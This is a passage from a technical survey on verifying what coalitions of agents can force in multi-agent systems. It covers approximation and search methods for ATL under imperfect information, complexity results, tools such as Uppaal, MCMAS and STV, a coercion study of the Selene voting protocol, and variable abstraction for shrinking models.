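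*Correct* and *wrong* are final states, and the formula to check is ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩F correct. The fixpoint computation starts with *correct*. In the next step it adds *genuine*, because signing there leads to *correct*, and *forged*, because refusing there does too. Then it adds the start state, because both of the worker's choices lead into the set, so the formula is true.

This verdict relies on the strategy "sign if genuine, refuse if forged", which the approver cannot carry out because it cannot tell the two apart. Its only uniform strategies are "always sign", which the worker defeats by sending a forged request, and "always refuse", which the worker defeats by sending a genuine one. Memory would not help, because the approver has observed the same things in both cases. The formula is therefore false under imperfect information.

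The computation goes wrong because Pre picks an action for each state separately, whereas a uniform strategy must pick one action for both kinds of request. An obvious repair is to add a state to the set only if one choice works from all the states the coalition cannot rule out. The repaired version gives the right answer in this example, but Jamroga and colleagues prove that it can report a strategy when none exists and can miss one that does exist.

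The repaired operation can miss an ability when the agent does not know how long something will take. Suppose the agent only has to wait for a payment. The payment arrives after one round from state q₀, and after two rounds from q₁, which leads to q₀. The agent cannot tell q₀ from q₁, but waiting works in both. The operation adds neither state because it requires success in the next round from both at once.

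The computation can also report an ability that the agent lacks. Suppose the goal already holds in the present state but cannot be reached from another state that looks the same to the agent. The computation accepts the present state immediately, even though the agent cannot rule out being in the other one.

Jamroga and colleagues report that simple fixpoints built from one-step abilities cannot express ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp under imperfect information, so no formula of this kind would fix the problem in general. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) tested the repaired version and found it much faster than exact checking. But the repaired version's verdicts did not correlate with the true ones on the formulas tested, so it would be useless for this purpose.

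### Searching among uniform strategies

The standard exact method, as *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes it, guesses an entire uniform memoryless strategy for the coalition, removes the transitions that the strategy never uses, and checks whether the goal holds on every remaining run. The last step is an ordinary CTL check, because once the coalition's choices are fixed, the other agents can only select one of the remaining runs. For formulas with several coalition operators, the algorithm starts with the innermost one and makes a separate guess for each.

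With the two requests, the checker might first guess "always sign". This fails because the run through *forged* still ends in *wrong* after the removal. "Always refuse" fails on the run through *genuine*. These are the only uniform strategies, so the checker can report that the approver lacks the ability.

A real computer cannot guess the right strategy every time, so its search time depends on the number of candidates. An agent with 3 available actions under each of 12 observations has 3¹² = 531,441 uniform memoryless strategies. Two such agents have about 2.8 × 10¹¹ strategy pairs. Testing them all at a million pairs per second would take a little over three days. With a third such agent, testing every combination at the same rate would take more than 4,700 years.

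The number of strategies does not by itself determine how hard the search is. In a model with 120 states, an agent with three actions and full information has 3¹²⁰ memoryless strategies, about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷, but the fixpoint computation finishes in at most 120 steps. It does not list the strategies, because it can choose an action for each state without revising earlier choices. Uniformity leaves far fewer strategies, but it requires the same action in all states that look the same to the agent, and an action that works in one of them may fail in another.

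Practical checkers avoid testing complete strategies one after another. The depth-first search in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) builds a strategy step by step as it moves through the model. If a partial strategy cannot succeed, the search goes back and changes an earlier choice, which rules out every complete strategy containing the failed part. It also compares partial strategies and drops those that are clearly worse than others. This pruning often helps a great deal, but the worst case remains exponential. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes the problem as hard in both theory and practice.

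### Proving inability with a cheap check

The checker can skip this search if the fixpoint computation shows that the coalition cannot succeed even with full information. An agent with full information can ignore the extra information and follow any uniform strategy, so a coalition that fails with full information also fails with less. This holds however much the members remember, because memory adds nothing to a plain ATL ability under full information. In the original payment system, ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩F paid is false with full information, so a worker with limited information cannot force a payment either, however much it remembers.

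Jamroga and colleagues call this an upper approximation, because it can overstate a coalition's abilities but never understate them. It is especially useful for collusion questions, because one negative result also covers every smaller coalition, whereas an exact check under imperfect information has to treat each one separately. If ten suspects together cannot force harm with full information, then none of the 1,023 coalitions among them can force it with less information. The result also holds even if the model omits a communication channel between agents, as long as that channel would only have passed on information about the state.

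A positive result proves much less. Suppose a rogue approver in the example with the two requests tries to handle the request wrongly, whether it is genuine or forged. With full information it could refuse the genuine request and sign the forged one, so the faster check finds ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩F wrong true. This is a false alarm, because the approver cannot tell the requests apart and so cannot guarantee the outcome.

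For a requirement such as ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm, false alarms only add checking time, because a more exact method can examine them. For the defenders' requirement ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬harm, the same error is dangerous because the check may accept a strategy that depends on information the defenders don't have, and so approve an unsafe system. A positive result for defenders therefore needs confirmation by a method that never overstates ability.

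### Proving ability with a lower approximation

Jamroga and colleagues also construct such a method, a fixpoint computation with a more careful step. The checker first links any two states that some member of the coalition cannot tell apart, then groups all states connected by a chain of these links. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ, the computation starts from the states in which every member knows that φ holds. It adds a whole group whenever the coalition has one uniform strategy that leads from every state in the group into the set built so far. The runs may take different numbers of rounds, but they must stay inside the group until they reach the set.

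This solves the delayed payment problem because q₀ and q₁ form one group, and waiting in either state leads to the goal without passing through any state outside the group. Grouping also prevents conflicting choices. A single agent's sets of indistinguishable states never overlap, but those of different coalition members can, and a checker that treated overlapping sets separately could assign contradictory actions to the same observation.

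If the lower approximation finds that a coalition has an ability, the coalition has it, but if it doesn't, the coalition may still have the ability. For example, an agent at a fork can go left or right, into one of two rooms that look the same to it. It has to press a green button in the left room and a red one in the right room. "Go left, then press green" is a uniform memoryless strategy that always works. The lower approximation misses this strategy because it requires one action that works in both rooms, even though the strategy never enters the right room.

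The same thing happens in TianJi and Castles, two games that researchers often use to test such checkers. Their states do not record some of the coalition's own earlier moves. Jamroga and colleagues argue that this makes the models unrealistic, since agents don't usually forget what they did a few steps ago. A modeller can fix this by adding a variable that stores the last move, but this increases the number of states.

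When both approximations agree, they settle the question. In the voting model from the previous section, they agreed for both the coercer's and the voter's formula with one to four voters, while the exact algorithm timed out on the coercer's formula with three or more voters. This is encouraging, although the model is small and has a simple structure. For single agents, both approximations take time proportional to the product of the model's size and the formula's length. For coalitions, the lower approximation can be slow to compute if the members see different things, because the links then create large groups.

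### How hard is the problem on an explicit model?

Complexity theory describes how the time or memory a checker needs grows in the worst case. The table assumes an explicit model, meaning that the checker's input lists every state and transition.

| What agents see | What they remember | ATL | ATL\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | current state only | P | PSPACE |
| everything | whole history | P | 2EXPTIME |
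| part of the state | current observation only | Δ₂P | PSPACE |
| part of the state | a bounded amount | Δ₂P | PSPACE |
| part of the state | whole history | undecidable | undecidable |

Model checking ATL with full information is in P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. The time is linear in the number of transitions, so a checker can usually finish if the model fits in memory.

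Δ₂P is just above NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly verify a proposed solution, even if it cannot quickly find one. Here the proposed solution is a uniform strategy. Kurpiewski describes Δ₂P as polynomial time with access to a subroutine that solves any problem in NP. A single NP question is not enough for ATL because a formula can contain several coalition operators, and a negated operator requires the checker to show that no strategy exists. In practice, a developer can pass each question to a general-purpose solver, which may be quick on one model and far too slow on a slightly larger one. According to *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023), the problem is NP-hard even for simple instances.

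*The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) places model checking for ATL\* with memoryless strategies in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, possibly in exponential time. If agents remember the whole history, model checking for ATL\* requires doubly exponential time, even with full information.

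The double exponential is less of a problem than it sounds, because it depends on the length of the formula. For the robot that has to clean and deliver, the checker translates F clean ∧ F delivered into an automaton with four states, which records whether the robot has done neither errand, only the cleaning, only the delivery, or both. It then combines the automaton with the model, which makes the model up to four times as large, and looks for a strategy in the result. The automaton's state is all the robot needs to remember. *ATL*AS* uses this method for infinite runs, where the result is a parity game. Each position in the game has a number, and the smallest number that recurs infinitely often determines the winner. The automaton can become enormous for long formulas, but Alur and colleagues show that for formulas of bounded length the time remains polynomial in the size of the model.

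Strategy Logic is harder to model check. With full information and perfect recall, the problem is non-elementary, so no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the running time. The one-goal fragment, in which each group of strategy quantifiers governs a single temporal goal, is no harder to check than ATL\*. But the coercion formula in the previous section falls outside this fragment because it compares two ways of responding to the same threat.

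### Why unlimited memory makes the problem undecidable

Alur and colleagues stated in 2002, relying on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, that ATL model checking is undecidable for cooperating agents with incomplete information and perfect recall. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this. The problem is undecidable because the agents see different things and have to coordinate over histories of any length. A modeller can build a game that such agents win only by simulating a Turing machine, so a checker that handled every such game would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

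Undecidability does not mean that every question of this kind is unanswerable. The upper approximation can still prove inability, since it holds for agents with any memory. Several special cases are also decidable:

- If every coalition in the formula has only one member, nobody has to coordinate. Alur and colleagues show that the problem then takes exponential time in games where the agents move in turn.
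- If the agents' information forms a hierarchy, so that one agent sees everything that the next one sees, the problem is decidable even for ATL\*, as *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) proves.
- If there is a fixed limit on memory, the problem stays in the same class as for memoryless strategies, according to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013). If the memory has to be finite but can be of any size, the problem is undecidable again.

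Even when an agent's memory has a fixed limit, the checker may have to search a very large number of strategies. Suppose the agent with 3 actions and 12 observations also has a notebook that can hold one of two marks. For each combination of mark and observation, it chooses an action and the next mark. The notebook increases the number of possible strategies from 531,441 to 6²⁴, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸.

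A modeller can also write the relevant memory into the states. If every state records what each agent has observed so far, memoryless strategies can achieve everything that perfect-recall strategies can. Jamroga and colleagues used this kind of model for the card game bridge. The approach works for games that end after a known number of moves, but recording the histories multiplies the number of states.

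### When the input is a short program

In practice, the input to a checker is a succinct model, which is a short program or a set of variables that generates the states, because a large model is impractical to write out state by state. A program with 30 Boolean variables can generate 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. An algorithm that is linear in the number of states is therefore exponential in the length of the program.

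In 2006, van der Hoek and colleagues analysed the complexity of ATL model checking for a simple modelling language, assuming full information. Each agent controls some Boolean variables and has a list of commands of the form "if this condition holds, you may set these variables to these values". ATL model checking for such programs is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas this is only assumed for NP-complete problems. Model checking Coalition Logic, the fragment of ATL whose only temporal operator is X, is PSPACE-complete for these programs. They note that in both cases, checking one program against a formula is as hard as deciding whether the formula has any model at all.

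Model checking CTL on concurrent programs has been shown to be PSPACE-complete. Checking that no run reaches harm (AG¬harm) is therefore in a lower complexity class than checking whether a given coalition can force harm. This is another reason to start with the universal check.

Under imperfect information, a strategy can become too large to write down. An agent that observes 20 Boolean variables may face 2²⁰ different observations, about a million, and a memoryless strategy is a table with an entry for each. If the agent can choose among three actions each time, the number of possible tables has about 500,000 digits.

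He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, determined the exact complexity for memoryless uniform strategies. They distinguish objective ability, which requires the strategy to succeed only from the current state, from subjective ability. Subjective ability is the stricter reading from the first section, and requires the strategy to succeed also from the other states that some member considers possible.

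| Logic | Ability | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | objective | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition Logic | subjective | between NP and Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL | either | Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL\* | either | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge | not applicable | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. A proposed solution may be exponentially long, like the table with a million entries, and checking it may take exponential time. P^NEXP covers problems that a polynomial-time program can solve by repeatedly calling a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) covers exponential-time computations that alternate a polynomial number of times between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". Strategy Logic formulas can alternate in the same way.

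The proofs also show where the difficulty comes from. He and colleagues let an agent stand for an unknown Boolean function. The variables it observes are the function's inputs and its action is the output, so a uniform strategy is the function's complete truth table. A coalition then has a strategy exactly when there is a set of functions that makes a formula true for all inputs. Every agent sees all the inputs under full information, but under imperfect information each function depends on its own selection of inputs, and the functions must still jointly make the formula true.

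The table corrects an earlier result. In 2015, Huang, Chen and Su placed ATL and ATL\* for succinct models, with objective ability, in the class NEXP. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the argument. The argument that the problem was at least as hard as NEXP used a formula from Coalition Logic, for which polynomial space is enough. The argument that it was no harder used a computation that alternates many times between "some" and "every", which only places the problem in the larger class AEXP(poly). The correction matters little in practice, since the worst case is impractical to compute in either class, but it affects how ATL compares with ATL\*.

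On explicit models, ATL\* is in a higher complexity class than ATL, which may help explain why some tools support only ATL under imperfect information. On succinct models, both are in the same class. He and colleagues therefore suggest that it might be possible to extend such a tool to ATL\* efficiently, but they have not tested this on a real modelling language.

When a goal takes only one round, objective ability is easier to check than subjective ability because only the actions in the current state matter. For subjective ability, the same strategy has to work in every state that the coalition's members cannot rule out, and a succinct model can contain exponentially many such states. Anyone who needs to know only whether a coalition would succeed from one particular state can therefore save a lot of work by checking objective ability. For goals that take several rounds, the worst-case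 complexity is the same for both.

All these complexity classes describe the worst program of a given length. They rule out a fast method that works for every program and formula, but a particular program with 30 variables may still generate only a few thousand reachable states, or most of its variables may have no effect on the formula.

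## What can Uppaal and the other model checkers decide?

Uppaal is a model checker for systems with clocks. Its standard queries cover what can or must happen when a system runs, but not what a coalition can force. An algorithm from 2025 adds coalition queries to Uppaal, but only for agents that see the whole state. Coercion usually depends on what agents cannot see, and checking it requires other tools. The largest models those tools have handled contain 70 to 94 million states but only a few agents.

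### How Uppaal represents a system

A Uppaal model is a set of timed automata that run in parallel, usually one per agent. A timed automaton consists of locations, edges between them, and clocks that all advance at the same rate. In a timed version of the payment system, the worker's automaton has an edge labelled *request!* and the approver's has one labelled *request?*. The labels refer to a shared channel, so the two agents must take these edges together. The approver's edge resets a clock x to 0 and leads to the location *deciding*. An invariant x ≤ 5 on that location forces the approver to leave it within five minutes. A guard x ≥ 1 on the edge to *signed* stops the approver from signing during the first minute.

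Kurpiewski describes Uppaal's other building blocks. An edge can pick a value from a range and update variables. Channels carry no data, so a sender writes its message to a shared variable for the receiver to read. To keep other agents from acting in between, the modeller can mark a location as committed, so that the system's next step must leave a committed location. A template with parameters generates many nearly identical agents, such as twenty workers. Kurpiewski recommends Uppaal for modelling largely because errors are easier to spot in its graphical editor than in a long text file.

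A global state consists of every automaton's location, the values of the variables and the values of the clocks. Clocks take real values, so there are infinitely many states. Uppaal therefore groups clock values into zones, which are sets described by constraints such as 1 ≤ x ≤ 5. It explores the model on the fly, starting from the initial state and generating successors only as needed. When checking whether a forged payment is possible, Uppaal can stop at the first one it finds, but it has to cover every reachable state to establish that none is possible.

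The standard queries are simple CTL formulas. E<> bad is true if some run reaches a bad state, A[] not bad is true if every run avoids it, and A<> paid is true if every run leads to payment. Like all CTL formulas, they cannot express which agents caused an outcome. If A[] not bad is true, no coalition can bring about the bad state. If it is false, Uppaal prints a run that reaches the bad state, but the run doesn't show which agents could have forced it.

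Uppaal Tiga, an extension that is now part of Uppaal, divides the edges between a controller and an environment and searches for a strategy for the controller. A modeller can test one coalition by giving its edges to the controller, but has to relabel the edges to test another. Tiga also cannot check nested formulas such as AG(pending → ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G¬paid), the property that whenever a payment is pending, the approver can prevent it from ever being paid.

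### Timed ATL inside Uppaal

*On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* removes both restrictions. Each action in the model belongs to one player, and a query can name any coalition, nest coalition operators and set deadlines.

The paper illustrates this with a game with three players and one clock. Player 3 cannot guarantee that the system reaches the goal, because player 1 can wait until the clock passes 3 and then steer the system to a location C, where it may stay forever. Player 2 alone can guarantee that the system reaches the goal, but not that it does so in less than five time units or without passing through C. Players 1 and 3 together can reach the goal without visiting C.

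Strategies in this version of timed ATL have no memory, but they may depend on the full state, including every clock. A negative verdict therefore also holds for players who see less, but a positive one may not, as with the upper approximation.

Players in a timed game act one at a time, so timed games cannot directly represent hidden simultaneous choices. In the matching game from the first section, whoever moved second would see the other's move and win. The semantics also allows players to act infinitely often without time passing. An opponent who can keep repeating a pointless action without delay could block a coalition forever, so a modeller has to exclude such loops.

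The algorithm uses a dependency graph. Each vertex represents a question about a formula and a set of states, and its edges lead to the questions its answer depends on. To decide ⟨⟨worker, approver⟩⟩F paid in the pending state, for example, the algorithm checks whether the payment has already happened and whether the same formula holds after each possible action. For each vertex it keeps a set of states known to satisfy the formula. This set starts empty, and whenever it grows, the algorithm updates the vertices that depend on it. The algorithm can stop as soon as the set at the root contains the initial state. An optional second set, of states known to violate the formula, lets it stop early on false formulas too. The backward computation described in the previous section, by contrast, may spend time on states the system can never reach.

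Many vertices differ only in their zones. Uppaal usually reduces their number with an inclusion check, which merges one vertex into another if the first's zone lies inside the second's. The new algorithm avoids these comparisons by immediately enlarging each zone to all clock values that the location's invariant permits, which leaves one vertex for each pair of location and formula. The verdicts remain exact, but the algorithm may follow edges that the real clock values never enable.

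The authors tested this on 236 combinations of model and query from three families:

- In the first family, trains share a bridge. Three trains cannot force a situation in which more than one train is crossing, and a single train cannot guarantee that it will ever cross.
- In the second, cowboys shoot at each other and have to reload. A lone cowboy cannot guarantee surviving for one second.
- The third is Phase King, a protocol with which the nodes of a network agree on a value. Three nodes that agree can stay in agreement if the network has at most five nodes.

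Inclusion checking made the algorithm more than ten times as fast as the naive version. Enlarging the zones made it almost ten times faster again on the hardest queries, but was a disadvantage on queries that take less than about a second. Tiga could handle the 150 queries that have no nested coalitions, although many of them required changes to the model, and it was about as fast as the new algorithm with inclusion checks. Adding the enlarged zones to Tiga made it almost ten times as fast. The paper reports time and memory per query but no state counts, so its results are hard to compare with those of other tools. The algorithms are planned for an upcoming release of Uppaal.

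### Tools built for strategic logics

MCMAS is one of the best-known model checkers for multi-agent systems. It supports ATL with knowledge operators and reads a text file that lists each agent's variables, actions and rules. Its designers built it mainly for full information, and according to Kurpiewski it checks abilities under imperfect information very inefficiently. It took 2.42 hours to decide a hand-picked bridge position with 346 states, and did not finish within 48 hours on positions with about 13,000. MCMAS-SLK extends MCMAS to Strategy Logic with knowledge operators. The coercion formula that compares a victim's possible responses to one threat requires this kind of language.

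Kurpiewski's tool, STV (StraTegic Verifier), specialises in agents with imperfect information and no memory. It can compute the upper and lower approximations and also search directly for uniform strategies. Its search methods and voting experiments concentrate on formulas without nested coalition operators.

ATL\*AS was the first tool to support full ATL\*, for agents that see and remember everything. The paper *ATL\*AS* compares the tool with MCMAS-SL[1G], a relative of MCMAS for one-goal Strategy Logic. In the test, several processes compete for a shared resource, and the formula requires that each process can ensure it never waits forever. On the six-process model, which has only 257 states, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours.

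ATL\*AS is much faster when every run is finite, because the automata for the formulas are then simpler. In this mode it checked a model with over 3 million states in less than an hour and a half. Formula length also limits the tool. On a small model of about 1,000 states, it handled a chain of 18 nested goals, but with 19, every program it uses to translate formulas into automata ran out of resources.

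The same paper models an attacker against two defenders who protect five servers on a shared budget. Verification took less than an hour even with more than a million states. The smallest budget that guaranteed protection was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the defenders' rule for judging suspicious activity. Real defenders would not see the attacker's moves, so the model restricts the defenders' actions according to a suspicion level based on what they have monitored. But when the model permits several actions, the defenders' strategy can still use the full state to choose among them. Defenders who follow the same rules with a realistic view of the network may therefore need a larger budget.

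The VITAMIN model checker includes Aruta and colleagues' translator from English. Their definitions of ATL and ATL\* assume full information and perfect recall, so VITAMIN with these definitions would suit questions about the most a coalition could do. Their experiments measure the accuracy of the translations, not how large a model the checker can handle.

None of these tools takes account of how likely an outcome is. Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Timed ATL*, add both probabilities and deadlines for agents with imperfect information and no memory. In their example, a voter can vote by mail, over the internet or at a polling station, and escapes coercion with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.99 respectively. The formula

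⟨⟨V⟩⟩≥0.8 F[0,8] v₁

means that the voter V has a strategy to vote for candidate 1 within 8 time units with a probability of at least 0.8. Internet voting is too risky for this and the polling station opens only at time 10, which leaves voting by mail.

Neither of the two robots at the carriage can force it to move, but a robot that tosses a coin in every round will almost certainly move it within ten rounds, whatever the other does. A probabilistic logic can also express this power if it lets agents randomise. Jamroga and colleagues define randomised strategies, but their prototype, which combines IMITATOR and PRISM, handles only deterministic ones. They point out that checking probabilistic ATL is undecidable for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall, even for a single-agent coalition.

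| Tool | Logic | Information and memory | Storage | Largest reported case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal with the 2025 algorithm | timed ATL | full, none | zones | no state counts |
| MCMAS | ATL with knowledge | mainly full, none | decision diagrams | 16,777 states (imperfect information) |
| MCMAS-SLK | Strategy Logic with knowledge | imperfect, none | decision diagrams | – |
| STV | ATL with knowledge | imperfect, none | explicit graph | 93.6 million states |
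| ATL\*AS | ATL\* | full, perfect recall | decision diagrams | over 3 million states (finite runs) |
| VITAMIN | ATL and ATL\* | full, perfect recall | – | – |
| IMITATOR with PRISM | probabilistic timed ATL | imperfect, none | – | – |

The sizes are not a ranking, because the tools solve different problems on different models.

### Why a diagram can hold more states than a list

An explicit checker stores each state separately, so its memory use grows with the number of states. A symbolic checker stores a description of a whole set of states, usually as a binary decision diagram. The diagram branches on the value of one Boolean variable after another until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". It stores identical parts only once.

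With 30 Boolean variables, the set of states in which an even number of them are true has 2²⁹ members, more than 536 million. Its binary decision diagram needs only 59 nodes, because after each test it only has to distinguish whether the number of true variables so far is even or odd.

The gain can disappear if the diagram tests the variables in a bad order. Suppose 15 voters each vote yes or no and a server keeps a copy of each vote. The set of states in which every copy is correct has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 members. If the diagram tests each vote next to its copy, it needs 45 nodes. If it tests all the votes before any of the copies, it must track every combination of votes, which takes 98,301 nodes, about three times the number of states. Finding the best order is a hard problem, and some sets have no compact diagram in any order.

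Experiments comparing explicit and symbolic model checking give mixed results. *ATL*AS* compares explicit and symbolic versions of its finite-run algorithm on a model built around a counter. The explicit version took more than 27 hours with nearly 500,000 states, far longer than the symbolic version needed for 3 million. But a counter is very regular, which suits the decision diagrams that the symbolic version uses.

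Kurpiewski found the opposite with an early model of the voting protocol Selene. MCMAS, which uses decision diagrams, took about four minutes for 16,777 states and more than two hours for 22,365. STV, using approximations on an explicit graph, handled 596,577 states in about 70 seconds. MCMAS computed exact answers and STV did not, so the difference in times can't be attributed to storage alone. Storing states compactly also doesn't reduce the number of strategies that an exact checker has to search under imperfect information. Kurpiewski accepts the higher memory use of explicit graphs because adding memory is easier than reducing running time.

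### The Selene study

Kurpiewski and colleagues' study of Selene is the most direct test of a strategic coercion formula on a real protocol. Their model leaves out the cryptography and has four kinds of agent: an election authority, a coercer, ordinary voters and a coerced voter. The coercer tells the coerced voter which candidate to choose. She votes and may vote again in later rounds. After the authority has published the votes and sent out the tracking numbers, she can show the coercer her real number, show a false one, or refuse to show any. The coercer then punishes her or leaves her alone.

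The formula is the one from the second section, about a voter who revotes k times and ends up voting for candidate i:

⟨⟨Coercer⟩⟩G((end ∧ revotes = k ∧ vote = i) → K_Coercer(vote = i))

Every run of the experiment had three candidates and one coerced voter. Kurpiewski and colleagues describe k as the number of revoting rounds the coercer can observe. The formula was true when k was the maximum number of revotes and false when k was one lower. Under that description of k, a coercer who can observe every round learns the vote, but one who misses a round may not.

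The table gives verification times for candidate 1. "Search" is the sequential depth-first search for a strategy, and "approx." is the fixpoint approximation.

| Agents | Revotes | States | Search, true formula | Approx., true formula | Search, false formula | Approx., false formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 36,300 | 0.003 s | 1.1 s | 0.3 s | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 10 | 106,000 | 0.009 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.5 s |
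| 5 | 3 | 1.55 million | 0.2 s | 14.8 s | 2.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 6 | 3 | 76.1 million | 0.5 s | 41.2 s | 5.2 s | 1.9 s |
| 7 | 3 | not generated | – | – | – | – |

The study stopped at seven agents because the program could not generate the seven-agent model within 20 hours on a server with 96 processors and 991 GB of memory. The figures count agents, so if they include the authority and the coercer, the largest completed model has four voters. Adding the fifth agent multiplied the number of states by 43, and adding the sixth multiplied it by 49. At that rate, a seventh would bring the total to about 3.7 billion states. Going from three to ten rounds of revoting only tripled the number of states.

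Once the model was built, checking it took seconds. If a formula is true, the search can stop at the first strategy that works, so it may visit only a small part of the model. Showing that a formula is false requires ruling out every strategy, but even that took only five seconds with 76 million states. This suggests that the coercer has few real choices in this model. Checking would probably take much longer for an agent with many options. Kurpiewski and colleagues warn that their parallel search, which was the fastest method on the largest cases with true formulas, can time out even on small models that branch more.

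Several optimizations failed or helped only a little. Partial-order reduction, which skips redundant orderings of independent events, cut the largest model by 30% to 53.4 million states, but the seven-agent model remained infeasible. Storing parts of the model in a database saved memory but made generation about ten times slower. A search that discards strategies dominated by others was much slower than the plain search, because no strategies in this model were redundant.

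Kurpiewski also reports results for the earlier Selene model, which covers a coercer's power over groups of voters. The largest version STV completed had 765,232 states, and a configuration with four voters and two candidates ran out of memory on a machine with 32 GB. The main tests checked four formulas on seven completed configurations, and the approximations settled only 10 of the 28 cases. In the three completed configurations with two candidates, the coercer could not guarantee that he would identify a culprit whenever somebody disobeyed. With two coerced voters and two candidates, however, he could guarantee that he would know somebody had disobeyed if both voters did.

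### Hard small models and easy large ones

The other experiments in Kurpiewski's thesis show that the number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. In the bridge models, STV checks whether one player has a strategy to win the remaining tricks of a card game. STV generated and checked a model with 70 million states in about 75 minutes, and its two approximations agreed on every bridge position of the standard kind. Better data structures cut the time to compute the lower approximation on one model with 2.4 million states from almost two and a half hours to three seconds.

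The same game is harder to check when the player forgets some of what has happened. With about 53,000 states, the approximations agreed in 80% of cases, and the checker ran out of memory on the next larger model. Random models were harder still, even with only 100 states. The approximations gave a definite answer in at most 20% of cases, and the search that discards dominated strategies reached its 90-second limit.

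That search works well where many strategies are redundant. In Castles, a game in which workers defend their own castle and attack others, it took 45 minutes to determine whether the workers of two castles could defeat the third in a game with seven workers. MCMAS exceeded four hours with only five workers. Kurpiewski suggests trying the approximations first, then this search, and other tools only if both fail.

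Another method starts with a strategy that assumes full information and tries to make it uniform, so that it picks the same action in states that look the same to the agent. The method can be stopped at any time, but the resulting strategy may still not be uniform, in which case the agent cannot carry it out. For a single drone on a map, the result was fully uniform in 60% of cases. For random models, it was uniform in every case when few states looked alike, but in only 10 to 20% of cases when many did.

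Two of the studies directly address how much power an attacker needs. In a small simulated factory with three robots, an attacker has to take over two of them to be able to disrupt production, or only one if the robots depend on charging stations.

The thesis's largest model describes a network of AI agents that train and share machine-learning models, while an intruder impersonates one of the participants. With five agents, the model has 93.6 million states and 624 million transitions. STV took about two hours to generate it and more than seven hours to check each formula. The checks showed that the intruder can keep the quality of at least one agent's model at or below a given level, but cannot do so for all of them. With six agents, the experiment exceeded the eight-hour limit.

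## How far does removing variables push the size limit?

Removing well-chosen variables from the agents' descriptions lets a modeller check about one and a half times as many agents. In experiments with Uppaal, the limit rose from five voters to eight in a model of postal voting, and from four to six or seven in a model of Estonian elections. Each added voter still multiplies the number of states, but by a smaller factor. The method's guarantee covers universal temporal properties, which must hold on every run, but not properties about what a chosen coalition can force.

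In the study of the voting protocol Selene, checking took seconds, but the program could not generate the model with seven agents. A reduction that starts from the full list of states would fail at the same point. Jamroga and Kim, in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), avoid this problem by deleting or merging variables in the agents' descriptions before any tool generates a global state. This method, called variable abstraction, deliberately discards information. Reductions that lose no information typically shrink a model at most tenfold, according to Kim, Jamroga and colleagues in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

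### Removing one variable from a small voting model

Jamroga and Kim explain the method with one voter and one coercer. The voter starts in the location *idle*, picks one of three candidates, stores the choice in a variable vt and moves to *voted*. She then either gives the coercer proof of her vote and moves to *obeyed*, or refuses and moves to *disobeyed*. If she gives proof, she copies vt into a shared variable sh, and the coercer copies sh into his own variable Kvt. If she refuses, he sets a variable Kref to 1. Either way, he moves from *idle* to *halt*. All variables start at 0.

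This model has ten global states: one before the vote, and three each for the locations *voted*, *obeyed* and *disobeyed*, which each occur with three values of vt. Removing vt takes four steps.

The program combines the agents' graphs into one whose nodes are pairs of locations, one for the voter and one for the coercer. It ignores the values of variables for now, so only four pairs are reachable.

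**Estimate the values of vt.** The program starts with the value 0 at the initial pair and with an empty set everywhere else. It then follows the edges and adds every value that an edge could produce. Whenever a set grows, the program revisits the locations that follow. It stops when no set changes, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many locations and values. The result is:

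| Voter, coercer | Possible values of vt |
|---|---|
| idle, idle | 0 |
| voted, idle | 1, 2, 3 |
| obeyed, halt | 1, 2, 3 |
| disobeyed, halt | 1, 2, 3 |

The estimate is exact here. In larger models it may include values that never occur, because the program tracks only the variables it is about to remove and assumes that an edge's conditions on any other variables might hold.

The program replaces each edge with copies, one for each value of vt. For example, the voter's edge from *voted* to *obeyed* contains the assignment sh := vt, so the program replaces it with three edges, which contain sh := 1, sh := 2 and sh := 3. The program also substitutes the value of vt into conditions, so vt = 2 becomes true in one copy and false in the other two.

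Dropping vt removes the variable from the voter's description and replaces assignments to it, such as the one on the edge from *idle* to *voted*, with "do nothing".

The reduced model has six states because *voted* and *disobeyed* now occur only once each. *Obeyed* still has three versions, since the coercer's variables record which proof he received. With n candidates, the number of states falls from 3n + 1 to n + 3.

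Every run of the original model has a counterpart in the reduced model, but the reduced model no longer links the proof to the vote. If the voter had to show her proof twice, the reduced model would also contain runs, absent from the original, in which she first proves a vote for candidate 1 and then a vote for candidate 2.

### Merging variables and limiting the scope

Deleting a variable sometimes discards too much, so a modeller can instead merge several variables into a new one that keeps only the relevant distinction. Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a postal voter who remembers which candidate she chose and whether she signed her declaration. The authority counts a ballot only if it is filled in and the declaration is signed. If only the count matters, a single true-or-false variable *valid* can replace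 both memories.

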